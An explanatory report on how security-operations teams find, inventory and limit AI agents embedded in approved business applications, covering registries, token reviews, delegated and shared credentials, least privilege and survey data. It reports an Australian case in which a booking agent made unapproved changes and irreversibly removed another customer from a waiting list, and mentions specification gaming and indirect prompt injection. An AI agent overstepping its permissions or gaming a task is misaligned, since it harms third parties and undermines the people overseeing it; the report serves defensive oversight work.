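# How security-operations teams oversee AI agents inside approved business applications

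## What security-operations teams do, and what AI agents add to the job

A security-operations (SecOps) team monitors an organisation's computer systems, investigates alerts and responds to incidents. Many such teams work from a security operations centre (SOC), which can be a physical room, a cloud service or an outside contractor. Most of their work concerns people who do harm, either outsiders who break in or, sometimes, insiders who misuse their access.

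SecOps teams now have AI agents to watch as well. The makers of office suites, customer-records systems and workflow platforms have added agents to products that companies approved years ago, and these agents can read records, write messages and change data without a person directing each step. Overseeing an agent means knowing that it exists and what it can access, having a record of what it did, and being able to limit or stop it. SecOps teams already do this for laptops, servers and employee accounts, but it is much less clear whether they can do it for agents with the same tools.

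### An ordinary day

A hypothetical restaurant-equipment distributor has 900 employees and six people in security operations. At 9:40 one morning, a sales employee's account logs in from a country where the company has no staff. Eleven minutes later, the account exports 4,000 customer records. Either event could be innocent on its own, since people travel and sales staff export records. But the login system and the customer-records application each keep an audit log that records who or what took each action and when. Both logs flow into the company's SIEM (security information and event management system), which gathers logs from many sources and raises an alert when entries match a rule. One of the team's rules covers this pair of events.

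An analyst picks the alert out from the others, a step known as triage, and phones the employee. The employee is at her desk in the office, so somebody else has her password. The analyst disables the account, ends its open sessions and starts working out which records the intruder took.

Most of this work begins with an alert. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, a survey for the SANS Institute, a training organisation, Crowley (2026) asked 444 security staff what triggers a response from their team. Alerts from laptops and servers came first at 86%, followed by automated SIEM alerts (78%) and reports from users (77%). Hunting for intruders without waiting for an alert came lower, at 63%. If no rule covers an action and no colleague reports it, security staff will probably not look at it.

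Security-operations teams also had too few people to handle their alerts before AI agents arrived. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports on a Ponemon Institute survey in which the average organisation generates 4,330 alerts a day and the seven people responsible for them investigate 37%. Crogl, which sells AI software for this work, paid for the survey. Those figures amount to about 230 alerts per person, or one every two minutes of an eight-hour shift, so either software does much of the investigating or "investigate" can mean a quick glance. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which also had a commercial sponsor, calculates that 4,500 alerts a day, at ten minutes each, would occupy nearly 94 analysts working without breaks.

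A few other tools feed the SIEM or act on what it finds. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on laptops and servers that monitors the programs running there and can cut a machine off from the network. Data loss prevention (DLP) rules block people and programs from improperly reading, copying or sending sensitive data. These rules often depend on sensitivity labels, such as "confidential", that someone has attached to a file or email. Identity and access management (IAM) controls who has an account, how they prove who they are, and what each account may open.

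Some accounts are used by programs rather than people. For example, an administrator might create a service account for a nightly job that copies orders into the bookkeeping system. An OAuth token lets one application reach data in another without the user's password. It carries a set of permissions and works until it expires or somebody revokes it. Security staff call these accounts, keys and tokens non-human identities.

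### Agents and assistants

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps with tools, such as reading records or sending messages, without a person directing each step. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the system plans, acts by calling a tool, looks at the result and revises the plan, keeping some memory of what has happened so far. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which is responsible for Australia's cyber security, humans set the goals, constraints and permissions, and the agent, unlike a chat system, then acts towards the goals over time "rather than simply providing advice or outputs".

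An embedded agent comes with an application the organisation has already approved, or is built on top of one. An embedded assistant is an AI feature in such an application that answers or summarises on request but does not act by itself. Durutlic makes a similar division in *SaaS-Managed AI*, an article for the agent-security vendor Zenity. The article's examples of assistants are Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack AI. Its examples of agents are those that a sales team with no security training might build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio or Salesforce's Agentforce.

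Real products do not always fit the division. Lazer and colleagues use a five-level scale, from a fixed answer to a single request (level 0) to continuous planning, acting and learning (level 4). An assistant that only looks up company documents before it answers is at level 2 because it uses tools, though its designers set the steps it follows.

The invented company's customer-records application has had an assistant for a year, which staff use to summarise a customer's history. In the spring, a vendor update adds an agent, and the head of customer service switches it on. The agent reads customer records, drafts emails and updates cases, the running files on each complaint or repair. An employee has to press "send" before any email goes out. This is an approval step, a point at which an agent must wait for a person to permit an action. The case updates have no approval step. The SecOps team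 hears about the agent informally, three weeks later. Many real security teams are no better informed about the agents in their own companies' applications.

Some of the best-documented failures in this area involve embedded assistants, which do not take actions. These failures are still relevant to agents, because assistants and agents work through the same permissions, depend on the same sensitivity labels to protect confidential material, and are recorded in the same audit logs. If a label fails to keep a confidential email out of an assistant's summaries, there is little reason to expect it to keep that email from an agent. Both are also vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or message and the AI model follows them as though they came from the user. But although an assistant's failures can reveal risks in an agent, a year without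 trouble from the assistant gives the invented company very little evidence about the agent, because the assistant never had the power to change a case.

Agents are quickly becoming able to do more work unaided. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for the evaluator METR in November that public models are improving rapidly at the skills AI research needs, and that those skills are getting harder to measure. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines as the time people need for software tasks that an AI system solves half of the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of those tasks doubled every four months on METR's original plot,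 and some abilities are still growing exponentially in the November update. The time horizon measures human working time, though people often misread it as how long an agent runs, and the AI system still fails half the tasks at that length. The steady gains are also in work with checkable answers, such as coding. Models did worse on work that calls for judgment. When METR's staff asked them to design new evaluations, none of the results were useful. Placating an angry restaurant owner is probably closer to this second kind of work. A SecOps team can no longer count on an agent getting stuck after a few minutes and coming back for help, and an agent that does pause will usually do so because somebody built in the pause.

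### Two assumptions that agents break

Security monitoring has long relied on software doing what its makers built it to do. Bugs are exceptions, but they tend to repeat, and a developer can usually find them in the code. When a familiar program does something new, the most likely explanations are an update or an intruder, and many detection rules depend on that.

Nobody writes out an agent's steps in advance, so new behaviour is ordinary. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a case from Australia in which a user asked an AI assistant, acting as an agent, to book gym classes. It made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted timeframe. It also took another customer off a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but national agencies already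 plan for it. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), produced with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other partners, has a separate heading for "behaviour risks". These include specification gaming, where an agent satisfies the wording of a task but defeats its purpose. According to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, partners release agentic AI guidance*, the other headings cover excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, complex connections between systems, and the difficulty of tracing who is accountable.

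The second assumption is that a logged-in account stands for a person. On the morning of the stolen password, the analyst could therefore settle the matter by phoning the account's owner and asking "was this you?" Service accounts were always an exception, but a manageable one, because the program behind a service account does the same few things at the same hours, so any change is easy to notice.

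An agent fits neither pattern. Under delegated access, it acts with the permissions of the person it works for, so the log may show her name beside actions she never took or saw. If the agent has its own account, the log shows the right name, but the agent's behaviour can vary as much as a person's, and the analyst can't call it to ask what happened. Suppose 4,000 customer records are opened overnight under the sales employee's name, and she tells the analyst it wasn't her. Before she had an agent, that meant a thief was using her account. Now it may mean either a thief or the agent preparing to draft renewal offers.

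Durutlic argues that existing tools miss this kind of activity. Identity controls govern who can use an agent but not what it then does, and a DLP rule fires on an email only after the agent has composed it. The argument suits a company that sells the missing tools, and it goes too far on DLP, since a rule that blocks an outgoing email blocks it whoever or whatever wrote it. The point about identity is harder to dispute. In a comment printed with Crowley's survey, the SANS instructor Maxim Deweerdt says that most teams he works with have engineered their endpoint coverage but only assumed their identity coverage. This weakness matters because an embedded agent typically runs on the application vendor's servers, where the customer cannot install EDR, so the most common trigger in Crowley's list is of little use. That leaves the SIEM, if the application's logs reach it, and users who notice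 something odd.

### Governance and operations

Oversight includes two jobs. Governance means deciding what agents may do and who is accountable for them, while operations means watching what they do and intervening when necessary. At the invented company, governance includes deciding whether the agent may edit the case of a customer who is suing. If the agent edits such a case when it isn't allowed to, the operations team's job is to notice and stop it.

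The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts security work into six functions. Its *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) defines only Detect, Respond and Recover as incident response. Govern, Identify and Protect are broader work that supports it. Leadership may keep the decision to shut down a critical service, owners of systems and data advise on priorities, and a written policy names the roles with authority to disconnect or switch things off.

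Security-operations teams need written rules for agents because what counts as an incident depends partly on those rules. NIST defines an incident as an occurrence that either jeopardises information or systems "without lawful authority" or violates a law or the organisation's own security or acceptable-use policies. NIST's examples all involve an attacker. When an agent uses permissions the company gave it to send a customer's file to the wrong supplier, the event does not clearly meet the first criterion, but it meets the second if the agent broke a company rule. If nobody has written rules for agents, the analyst on shift has to make a governance decision about what counts as a violation while the event is still happening.

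This drift has several causes, though its extent is hard to measure. A new application normally goes through purchasing and a security review, where somebody has to say what it is for. An agent that arrives in an update to an old application can skip both, so the first people who have to take a view on it may be those who receive the alert. They also hold the logs and can disable accounts. Official advice is another cause. ASD (2026) tells organisations to start with low-risk tasks and to bring agents under continuous monitoring, identity management and their existing cyber-security frameworks, which security staff run in most companies. The advice is sensible, and for monitoring it is probably the only practical arrangement. But a SecOps team has no special knowledge of which customers the agent should write to or what a case file should contain. The head of customer service does, and at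 the invented company she assumed that the vendor's approval years ago had settled the matter.

A SecOps team has two gaps in its oversight of agents. The visibility gap consists of the agents and agent actions that the team cannot see. An agent inventory (a maintained list of agents with their owners, purposes, permissions and connections) closes part of this gap, and usable audit logs close more of it. The control gap consists of agent actions that the team can see, or could foresee, but cannot limit or stop. In July, ASD (2026) called for monitoring that shows what agents do while a task is running, and for mechanisms to interrupt or halt them.

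Closing the first gap can widen the second, because an action that the team can now see but still can't stop moves into the control gap. Once analysts at the invented company know about the agent, they ask for access to the case histories and can watch it change one case after another. Only the application's administrator, who works in customer service and leaves at five, has the rights to switch it off.

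## How agents arrive in approved applications, and how teams find them

Most companies review a software vendor before they buy. Somebody in purchasing or security asks where the vendor stores data and which other firms handle it, then adds the application to a list of approved software. Any repeat reviews happen at fixed intervals. NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes research and training on non-human identities, says many companies do these reviews quarterly or annually, while a vendor can change what a product does in days. An AI feature can therefore run for months under an approval based on an older version of the product.

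Teams cannot see this from the approved list, because the application keeps its name. Suppose the invented company approved its customer-records application five years ago, as a database that sales and service staff type into. Since the spring it has been changing cases by itself, but it is still on the list, with a date and a signature.

Vendors publish lists of sub-processors, the outside firms that handle customers' data for them. NHI Mgmt Group treats the appearance of OpenAI or another AI provider on such a list as a common sign of a new AI feature. Notices about these lists often don't reach the security team because they tend to go to whoever manages the contract, who may have no reason to forward them.

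NHI Mgmt Group recommends a fresh review of the data involved, the permissions, the logging and the contract for each new AI feature. That is right in principle, but a company with several hundred applications could spend all its time on these reviews. A narrower rule would reopen the review only when a feature sends data to a new firm, or when it can change a record or send a message without a person's involvement. Under that rule, the invented company would probably have reviewed its customer-records application twice in two years, once for the assistant and once for the agent, which seems manageable.

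Use of such features is already heavy in some places. Obsidian Security, which sells security tools for online applications, counted 69,749 interactions in 30 days between users and corporate data through embedded AI features, according to NHI Mgmt Group. The figure can't be converted to a rate without knowing how many companies or employees it covers. It also counts people using AI features, so much of it may be assistants summarising documents on request.

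### Four ways in

Sometimes the vendor switches the agent on. In December 2025, Microsoft's guide to the Agent Registry, the list of agents in the Microsoft 365 admin centre, described a group of agents that Microsoft pins by default for all users. Pinned agents appear in every employee's Copilot window, ready to use, without any action by the employee. Older apps can also gain AI features. If a developer updates an app to work with Copilot, and an administrator has preapproved or preinstalled it, the app updates for its assigned users and starts working with Copilot. If a developer adds Copilot support to an app that an administrator has blocked, the app comes back with AI features when somebody unblocks it. An administrator made a decision about the app in each of these cases, but may have been considering a product without AI.

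Microsoft is stricter with agents that a customer's own developers build in Copilot Studio, its tool for making agents. When a developer updates one, staff keep the old version until an administrator approves the new one. Other vendors set their own defaults, so a security team has to check each product's defaults.

An administrator can also enable an agent deliberately. In Microsoft 365, this leaves a good record. The queue lists each request with the agent's name, publisher and date, and the administrator can read what data and tools the agent uses before choosing which employees get it. But the record only helps people who look at it. According to Microsoft, only two administrator roles can approve requests or assign owners, and people in other roles have view-only access. Many companies give those two roles to IT staff outside security. At the invented company, the head of customer service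 made the decision and the application's administrator works for her, so the entire record stayed inside one department.

A third route starts with employees who are not programmers. On platforms such as Copilot Studio, Power Automate and ServiceNow, a sales analyst can describe a task, connect some data and have a working agent the same afternoon. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) says that making one "just feels like assembling a shortcut". ("Shadow" technology is technology that staff use without the IT department's knowledge or approval.) Microsoft requires an administrator to approve such an agent before it becomes available to the whole organisation. But builders can also share agents directly with colleagues or groups, according to Practical 365, a site for Microsoft administrators. An agent that serves six people in the sales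 department may never need wider publication.

Finally, an employee can connect an outside agent to an approved application. For example, she might sign up for a meeting-notes service and click "allow" when prompted to let it read her mail and calendar. The service then receives an OAuth token. The approved application has not changed, but an agent on another company's servers can now read data in it. NHI Mgmt Group lists a breach that began this way, in which an unmanaged token held by the AI application Context.ai exposed customer data at Vercel, a web-hosting company.

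The last two routes avoid a checkpoint that older business software had. Randolph Barr, the security chief of Cequence Security, told SecureWorld for *Shadow AI's Next Act* (2026) that engineers or the IT department used to have to roll out a new application, and that this requirement worked as a control. Now, he said, "anyone with a browser can wire up an agent over lunch".

### What each route leaves behind

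Every route leaves a trace, but in different places, so no single discovery method covers them all. The table adds a fifth case, an agent that an employee installs on a laptop. Such an agent can open approved applications with the employee's login, although it is not embedded in them.

| How the agent arrives | Trace it leaves | Method most likely to find it | What that method misses |
|---|---|---|---|
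| The vendor switches it on | Release notes, notices to administrators, perhaps a new sub-processor | The vendor's own registry or admin console | Whether anyone uses it, and on which data |
| An administrator enables it | A request, an approval, a changed setting | The vendor's registry, or a staff declaration | Applications whose consoles the security team cannot open |
| A business user builds it | An entry on the building platform | That platform's registry | Some drafts, and platforms that nobody has connected |
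| An employee connects an outside agent | A consent record and a live token | A review of tokens | What the agent does with the data, and keys that staff paste in by hand |
| An employee installs one on a laptop | A program on the device and its network traffic | An endpoint scan | Products missing from the scanner's list, and unmanaged devices |

A token review checks the access that employees and administrators have granted to outside software, so it is the obvious way to find the meeting-notes service. But the review shows only a product's name and permissions, and a scheduling tool that gained an agent last month can look exactly as it did when the employee first clicked "allow". The same problem arises in purchasing when a company approves a product that later gains an agent, but here individual employees give the approval.

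Network monitoring works best when a laptop connects directly to an outside AI service. An embedded agent may create no new connections to detect, because the employee's laptop connects to the same application as always and the vendor's servers contact the AI model outside the customer's network.

NHI Mgmt Group favours monitoring inside the browser, where software can record an employee using an AI feature on a particular page. It argues that logs, configuration lists and token scans can show that a feature exists but often cannot prove that somebody used it on sensitive data. This argument is fair for assistants, which wait for a person to ask, but weaker for agents, because an incoming customer email can start an agent when no employee has a browser open for the software to monitor.

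Endpoint scans look for agents on laptops. Microsoft Defender, for example, finds local agents from a supported list on Windows machines that the company has enrolled, according to Microsoft's documentation. The list includes well-known products such as Claude Code, Cursor and ChatGPT Desktop, but it will not include an agent that somebody wrote last week. In *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* (2026), Wes Miller of the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft describes the range of agents that Defender helps to protect as "narrow but important".

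The lists of named AI tools are growing. In August, Microsoft (2026) named seven products on a preview page for "shadow AI", but an administrator could block only one, an agent called OpenClaw. Three months later, Nair (2026), in *Manage And Monitor 40 Local AI Agents In Microsoft 365 Admin Centre*, listed 23 developer tools (the 40 in the title is hard to account for). Microsoft's tools could detect all 23 but block only seven. Somewhat oddly, an administrator could block the Claude Code extension for a popular code editor, but not Claude Code itself. Administrators could find the other 16 tools but not block them, so better discovery only moves these agents from the visibility gap into the control gap.

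Most of these tools can't find the customer-records agent at the invented company. The agent runs inside the application, so a token review finds no outside software. It adds no new network address and doesn't run on a laptop. The vendor's console has listed it since the day it went live, but nobody in security operations can log in to that console. The team learned of the agent by chance, three weeks late, from a colleague, which loosely counts as staff declaration.

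### What a vendor's registry covers

The vendor's registry therefore matters most for embedded agents. Microsoft's registry is a useful example because the company has tried to extend it well beyond its own products, and because its documentation shows how the coverage has changed.

Microsoft (2025) announced Agent 365, its product for listing and managing agents, in November 2025. It promised "a comprehensive inventory of all agents" in an organisation, with shadow agents to be added soon. By May 2026, Microsoft reported, a first preview connected Agent 365 to Amazon's and Google's clouds. In June it could connect to four outside platforms: Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce Agentforce and Databricks Genie. According to Microsoft, an administrator had to supply credentials for each platform and press a button to import its agents, and scheduled updates were still to come.

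Microsoft (2026) announced on 17 November that an administrator now connects a platform once, and Agent 365 then syncs that platform's agents along with details of their owners and tools. Microsoft is also giving agents from eleven outside platforms, including Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and UiPath, identities in Entra, its system for accounts and logins. It expects to finish in December. The feature is still in preview, and its capabilities vary by platform.

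By Microsoft's count, organisations have registered more than 50 million agents since Agent 365 went on sale in May. Many of these registrations probably required no decision, because agents that customers build with Copilot Studio, Microsoft Foundry and Agent Builder join automatically, according to Microsoft's *Connect existing agents*. This is good design, since a list that people must remember to fill in soon goes out of date. But it also means the total largely reflects how many agents people build with Microsoft's tools, and is little help in estimating what share of all agents a typical customer can see.

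The larger limitation is that a registry can discover agents only on platforms that someone has already identified and connected. Somebody has to know that the sales department uses Agentforce, and somebody with rights in Salesforce has to grant the connection. In June, that meant creating an app in Salesforce, giving it a set of permissions, and copying a key and a secret into Microsoft's form. If the department that bought the platform doesn't want the scrutiny or never answers the email, its agents stay out of the registry. The November release adds a step-by-step wizard that makes setup easier, but the same people still have to grant permission.

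These connections can also create risks. In its June instructions for Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft asked for an account that could run and delete agents as well as list them. The key to such an account is a powerful non-human identity that the team must protect and inventory. With the November release, teams no longer need to store long-lived keys for supported platforms.

Administrators have an incomplete view of agents even within Microsoft's own products. They can see unfinished drafts from Copilot Studio but not from Agent Builder, Foundry or SharePoint, and a draft may already be running because developers test agents before submitting them. Practical 365 notes that the inventory lists an agent built by an employee as "shared" whether or not the employee has shared it, so analysts can't use the label to judge how many people use the agent. More complex custom agents have no standard description,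 so analysts must open the tool used to build them to find out what they can do.

The agents an analyst sees also depend on which screen they open. According to Microsoft's *Agent registry convergence*, the full inventory is in Agent 365, while the Entra admin centre shows only agents that have an Entra identity. Some older entries may be missing from the registry until someone registers them again. Under Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026), agents registered through an older interface would stop working unless their owners re-registered them by 15 June. Defender has a combined page, with agents from Agent 365 on one tab and those found on laptops on another. Viewing the full list requires a suitable role but no special licence, so cost should not keep a SecOps team from looking at it.

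Other companies sell registries that cover several vendors' platforms. Palo Alto Networks' *Introducing SaaS Agent Security* lists Copilot Studio, ServiceNow, Agentforce and Google's Gemini for Workspace among the platforms its product can inspect. ServiceNow's *AI Service Graph Connector for Microsoft* describes how to add agents from Microsoft's Foundry to ServiceNow's own list once an administrator has set up access. These tools also depend on connections, and they have gaps of their own. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Agent Discovery Limitations*, which covers the company's separate product for agents on cloud platforms, warns that on Microsoft's Azure the product shows how an agent is configured but not when anyone ran it. On Amazon's cloud, the product can attribute one version's activity to other versions of the same agent.

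Companies that use two or three of these tools will probably get different totals, because the tools define a single agent differently. Defender counts each combination of user, device and type of agent, so an employee who runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop adds one entry. Foundry's newer version counts every version of an agent separately, so a company's total could rise by dozens in a month because its developers published updates. It would help to record which definition produced a total before reporting it to the board.

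### When staff stop asking

Because technical methods miss many agents, a company also depends on employees to report the ones they build or enable. Whether employees report them depends partly on how the company responds when they ask about using agents.

The best evidence on this comes from *Reimagine 2026*, a study by the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS). Over nine months, AWS held confidential interviews of 45 to 60 minutes with 154 executives at 128 organisations in 23 industries, according to *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026). Some of these organisations still put AI projects through reviews designed for six-month IT programmes. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for permission, some teams stop asking. The AWS study describes the policy as "pushing it underground".

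Interviews with executives can show that this happens and why, but not how often. Executives are also describing the behaviour of staff several levels below them, who have good reason to keep quiet about it. And AWS sells services for building agents, so it gains when approvals speed up. The mechanism is still easy to believe, because if approval takes a month and the agent takes an afternoon to build, only the most patient employees will ask. Barr, from the security side, also predicts that people will bypass governance if it feels like a roadblock.

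Sorting requests before they reach a reviewer seems better than dropping the review. Markovic describes a decision tree that Rafael Cavalcanti, the chief data officer of the Brazilian bank Bradesco, built for this. Its questions cover whether the agent uses personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person needs to check its work. Each combination of answers has a fixed risk level and matching controls. Most requests could then get an answer the same day. The customer-records agent at the invented company would have rated near the top of the risk scale, because it handles personal data, works live and changes cases without a person's approval. The head of customer service could have found that out in ten minutes, and security operations would have had a record of the agent before it went live.

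A declaration also provides information that scans usually can't. The platform may record who created an agent, but the creator often knows why it exists and which customers it should leave alone. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 59% of respondents reported clear documentation of their agents' purposes, though presumably only for the agents they knew about.

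### How much goes unseen

In the same survey, 68% of respondents said they had strong visibility into their AI agents, yet 82% said they had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% said this had happened more than once. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry body, collected the 418 online responses in January 2026 from IT and security professionals at organisations of various sizes and locations. Token Security, which sells tools for finding and controlling agents, paid for the project and helped to write the questionnaire.

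At least 50% of respondents (68 + 82 − 100) must have both claimed strong visibility and found unknown agents. That is nearly three quarters of those who claimed strong visibility. The overlap could be as high as 68%, and it would be about 56% if the two answers were unrelated.

The Cloud Security Alliance calls this misplaced confidence, but the totals alone do not prove it because they don't show how many confident respondents found an unknown agent. If that share was as low as the totals allow, about 74% of confident respondents found one, compared with every respondent without strong visibility. Confidence would then be a reasonable, if weak, guide to how well a company knows its agents. If the share was as high as possible, every confident respondent found one, and confidence would be a much worse guide.

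Treating a discovery as a failure also favors teams that don't look for agents. A team that has no discovery tools and never looks will find no unknown agents, and this survey would place it in the same 18% as companies that had none. A team that connects a new registry may find thirty within a day. The press release's headline, "82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments", differs from what the survey measured. Respondents reported agents that they had found, and they could not report agents that they still didn't know about.

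The discoveries show that agents entered these organisations without security or IT knowing, which is a failure of the approval process even where the discovery process worked well. The Cloud Security Alliance distinguishes operational visibility, meaning a reasonable sense of what is running, from confidence that every agent is identified and subject to control. A respondent can honestly claim the first and still find an unknown agent every few months. The question also covered any "agent or workflow" that security or IT had not known about, so some of the finds may have been ordinary automated workflows.

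Forty percent of respondents said unknown agents had arisen in online applications with built-in automation, the closest category to the embedded agents discussed here. The same share named workflows built by developers, while more named internal automation and scripting environments (51%) and AI platforms with their custom tools and plugins (47%). Approved applications are thus a common source of unknown agents but not the main one. The ranking may partly reflect where people looked, since a security team can usually search its own company's scripts more easily than the settings of a vendor's product.

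The Cloud Security Alliance asked about inventories directly in a second survey, for the identity company Strata. In *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), 21% of respondents keep a real-time registry of agents, 32% keep one that is not updated live, 32% plan to build one within a year, and 8% have none. Those who plan to build one presumably lack one now, so about 40% were working without any list. The two surveys had different samples, so their figures can't be directly compared, but it is hard to see how 68% of organisations could have strong visibility if only a little over half keep any kind of list. The people who claim "strong visibility" probably use the term more loosely.

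The registries that exist are also scattered. Of the respondents, 60% said they keep them in a custom or standalone database, 42% in the system that manages logins, and 34% in an internal catalogue of services. These figures add up to well over 100%, which means many organisations have more than one partial list.

Security teams can track 44% of the applications, agents and automations that business users build, according to a commonly cited figure from Nokod's *The Invisible Enterprise AI Jungle* (2026). This is the press release for a survey of 200 security chiefs by Nokod, which sells protection for such agents. It also reports that more than 80% of teams lack full visibility of what business users build. That figure is plausible, and perhaps low, because few people could truthfully claim to see everything. The 44% is best read as an average guess, because security chiefs who can't see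 everything don't know the total needed to calculate a percentage. It still shows that they think they are missing most of what their colleagues build, which is much more pessimistic than the 68% in the Token survey.

A better design would compare what a company expects with what a search finds. SecureWorld describes the closest example, research by ThreatDown, the business arm of the security company Malwarebytes. The research found that 74% of organisations were running more AI tools than they had expected. Among those that predicted five or fewer, 30% had 16 or more. Organisations also guessed that about a third of their employees used AI tools day to day, when the median was 58%. The research covered AI tools rather than agents, so the result includes every employee who keeps a chatbot open in a browser tab. Still, it shows that people underestimated how much AI was in use even when someone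 was about to check.

SecureWorld compares that figure with one from Pathlock, another security vendor, whose survey of 286 decision-makers in May 2026 found that 51% were not confident that they knew all the agents in their systems. The first figure measures surprise at the number of tools, while Pathlock's measures doubt about a list of agents, although SecureWorld treats them as agreeing on the size of the problem. Pathlock's figure is more useful next to the Token survey, in which two thirds of respondents claimed strong visibility. The two results can both be true if strong visibility allows for some unknown agents.

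Together, the surveys make it very likely that unknown agents are common, but they don't show how many there are or how much they matter. A more useful measure would be the time between an agent's first action and the day the security team learns of it. The 82% in the Token survey would include both the invented company, which took three weeks to learn of its agent, and a company that connected the same application to a registry and saw the agent the next morning.

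## Whose permissions an agent uses

A security team that finds an agent learns the agent's name and possibly its owner. The account or token the agent uses determines what it can open or change, because a business application checks the account's permissions regardless of the task.

When the analysts at the invented company learn of the customer-records agent, they ask the application's administrator which account it runs under. It uses two. When an employee clicks "draft a reply", the agent uses that employee's login. When a customer's email starts the agent at night, nobody is logged in, so it uses an old service account belonging to the nightly job that copies orders into the bookkeeping system. The setup screen suggested that account, and the head of customer service accepted it. The screen also offered a third option further down, an identity for the agent alone.

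### Delegated access

Delegated access, where the agent borrows an employee's permissions, is the most common pattern according to Microsoft, which calls it the on-behalf-of flow.

Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* describes how an agent gets access to an employee's data. The employee signs in to the agent's application and receives an access token, which names her and is valid only for that application. When she asks the agent about a complaint, it needs to read her mailbox. The first token doesn't give access to her mailbox, so the agent's software exchanges it for a second one, which also names her and is valid only for mail. Microsoft's login system, Entra, checks the company's access rules before it issues each token.

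The agent can therefore reach no more than she can, and the token may allow less. This does limit the agent, but often not by much. At the invented company, every sales employee can open every customer record, because nobody saw a reason to divide the records by territory. An employee might look at twenty a day, while an agent could read them all in a morning.

When an agent uses a salesperson's permissions, someone reviewing them sees access that fits her job, and nothing looks wrong. When she leaves the company, IT disables her account and the agent can't get new tokens in her name, although one it already holds may work until it expires. If she moves to another department and keeps her old permissions, the agent keeps them too.

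Because of this automatic clean-up, an agent that six colleagues rely on stops working the day its builder resigns. Some builders avoid the problem by storing their own login in the agent. Particle.news' *Orphaned AI Agents Create Hidden Access Risks in Enterprises* describes agents that inherit their creators' permissions and keep live credentials after those people change roles or leave. Anyone who uses such an agent gets the access of its builder, who may have been far more senior.

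Delegated access also becomes harder to trace when one agent calls another. The employee who let the first agent act for her may not know that the second exists. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, warn that when agents pass instructions and credentials along a chain, software rarely verifies who trusts whom, and companies rarely decide who is accountable.

### A shared account or key

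In the second arrangement, an administrator creates a service account or an API key (a fixed string of characters that a program sends with each request) and stores it in the agent's settings. Other programs may use the same account or key.

The agent can then do anything the account can do. At the invented company, the order-copying account can read customer records, orders and bank details. It can also edit cases, because somebody added that permission for a data migration and never removed it. The nightly job has run the same few queries for years, so the extra permission did no harm. But the agent chooses its own steps, and any of them could edit a case.

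Employees who can instruct the agent also gain some of this access. A temporary worker who isn't allowed to open bank details could ask the agent for them. OffSeq's *Who Approved This Agent?* calls this "agentic authorization bypass". Delegated access prevents it, as long as the agent uses the access of the person asking.

A reviewer who sees an account with a plausible name and an approved purpose can't tell from its permissions that an agent now uses it. The activity records don't show this either, because every program that uses the account appears under the same name.

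The account an agent uses keeps working when an employee leaves, which is much of its appeal. But if she kept a copy of the key, that also works until someone changes the key, which interrupts every program that depends on it. If the agent calls a second agent, an easy way to connect them is to give the second agent the same key. Both then have the same access, even if the second needs only a delivery date.

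### An identity of the agent's own

The third arrangement gives each agent its own account and permissions, with a named person responsible for it. The agent's access can be narrower than any employee's. The customer-records agent, for example, might be allowed to read the records of customers with open cases and edit those cases, but have no access to bank details. A reviewer can see the agent's permissions listed beside its name and ask whether it needs each one.

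An agent keeps running after the employee responsible for it leaves, so someone else has to take over. Otherwise nobody looks after the agent, even though it is correctly labelled.

Even when each agent has its own identity, one agent can pass another data that the second couldn't open itself. Suppose the customer-records agent asks a bookkeeping agent whether a customer has paid. The bookkeeping agent looks up the account under its own, wider permissions and returns the payment history with the bank details attached. Each agent has stayed within its permissions, but the bank details are now in a draft email. To prevent this, the bookkeeping agent would have to check the requesting agent's permissions as well as its own. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a model that records each hand-over between agents as a separate, verifiable relationship, which would at least let a reviewer reconstruct the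 chain.

### Why least privilege is hard to set

Least privilege is the rule that each account should have only the access its task requires. The rule is fairly easy to apply to a nightly job because a developer lists the data the program reads, an administrator grants access to that data, and the list stays correct until somebody changes the program.

The customer-records agent has no such list, because the access it needs depends on what customers write. One email is about a broken oven and the next disputes an invoice from 2023. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent fails on the second email and the customer-service department complains at once. Permissions wide enough for every email give the agent more access than it needs for nearly all of them, but the excess causes no trouble until something goes wrong, so permissions tend to grow. Eric Olden, a software executive interviewed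 in TechNadu's *The Identity and Access Tug-of-War Between AI Agents and Humans*, says that teams in a hurry grant broad permissions to "just make it work" and rarely return to them.

Permissions that are sensible individually can also cause problems when combined. Kurtz and Krawiecka point out that a series of authorised steps may produce a result that nobody approved in any single decision. Reading repair histories and drafting emails are both part of the agent's job, but the two permissions together let it send one restaurant's repair history to a competitor.

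Their preferred remedy is just-in-time access, which grants a permission when a task begins and withdraws it when the task ends. For the customer-records agent, a workable rule would allow access only to the record of the customer whose email started the task, with exceptions for cases such as a restaurant chain with one account per branch. This approach is harder to apply to an agent with a broader job, because somebody has to decide what each task requires. If the agent decides, the rule limits very little. Limits on single actions, such as requiring approval before a refund, can restrict some of what permissions don't.

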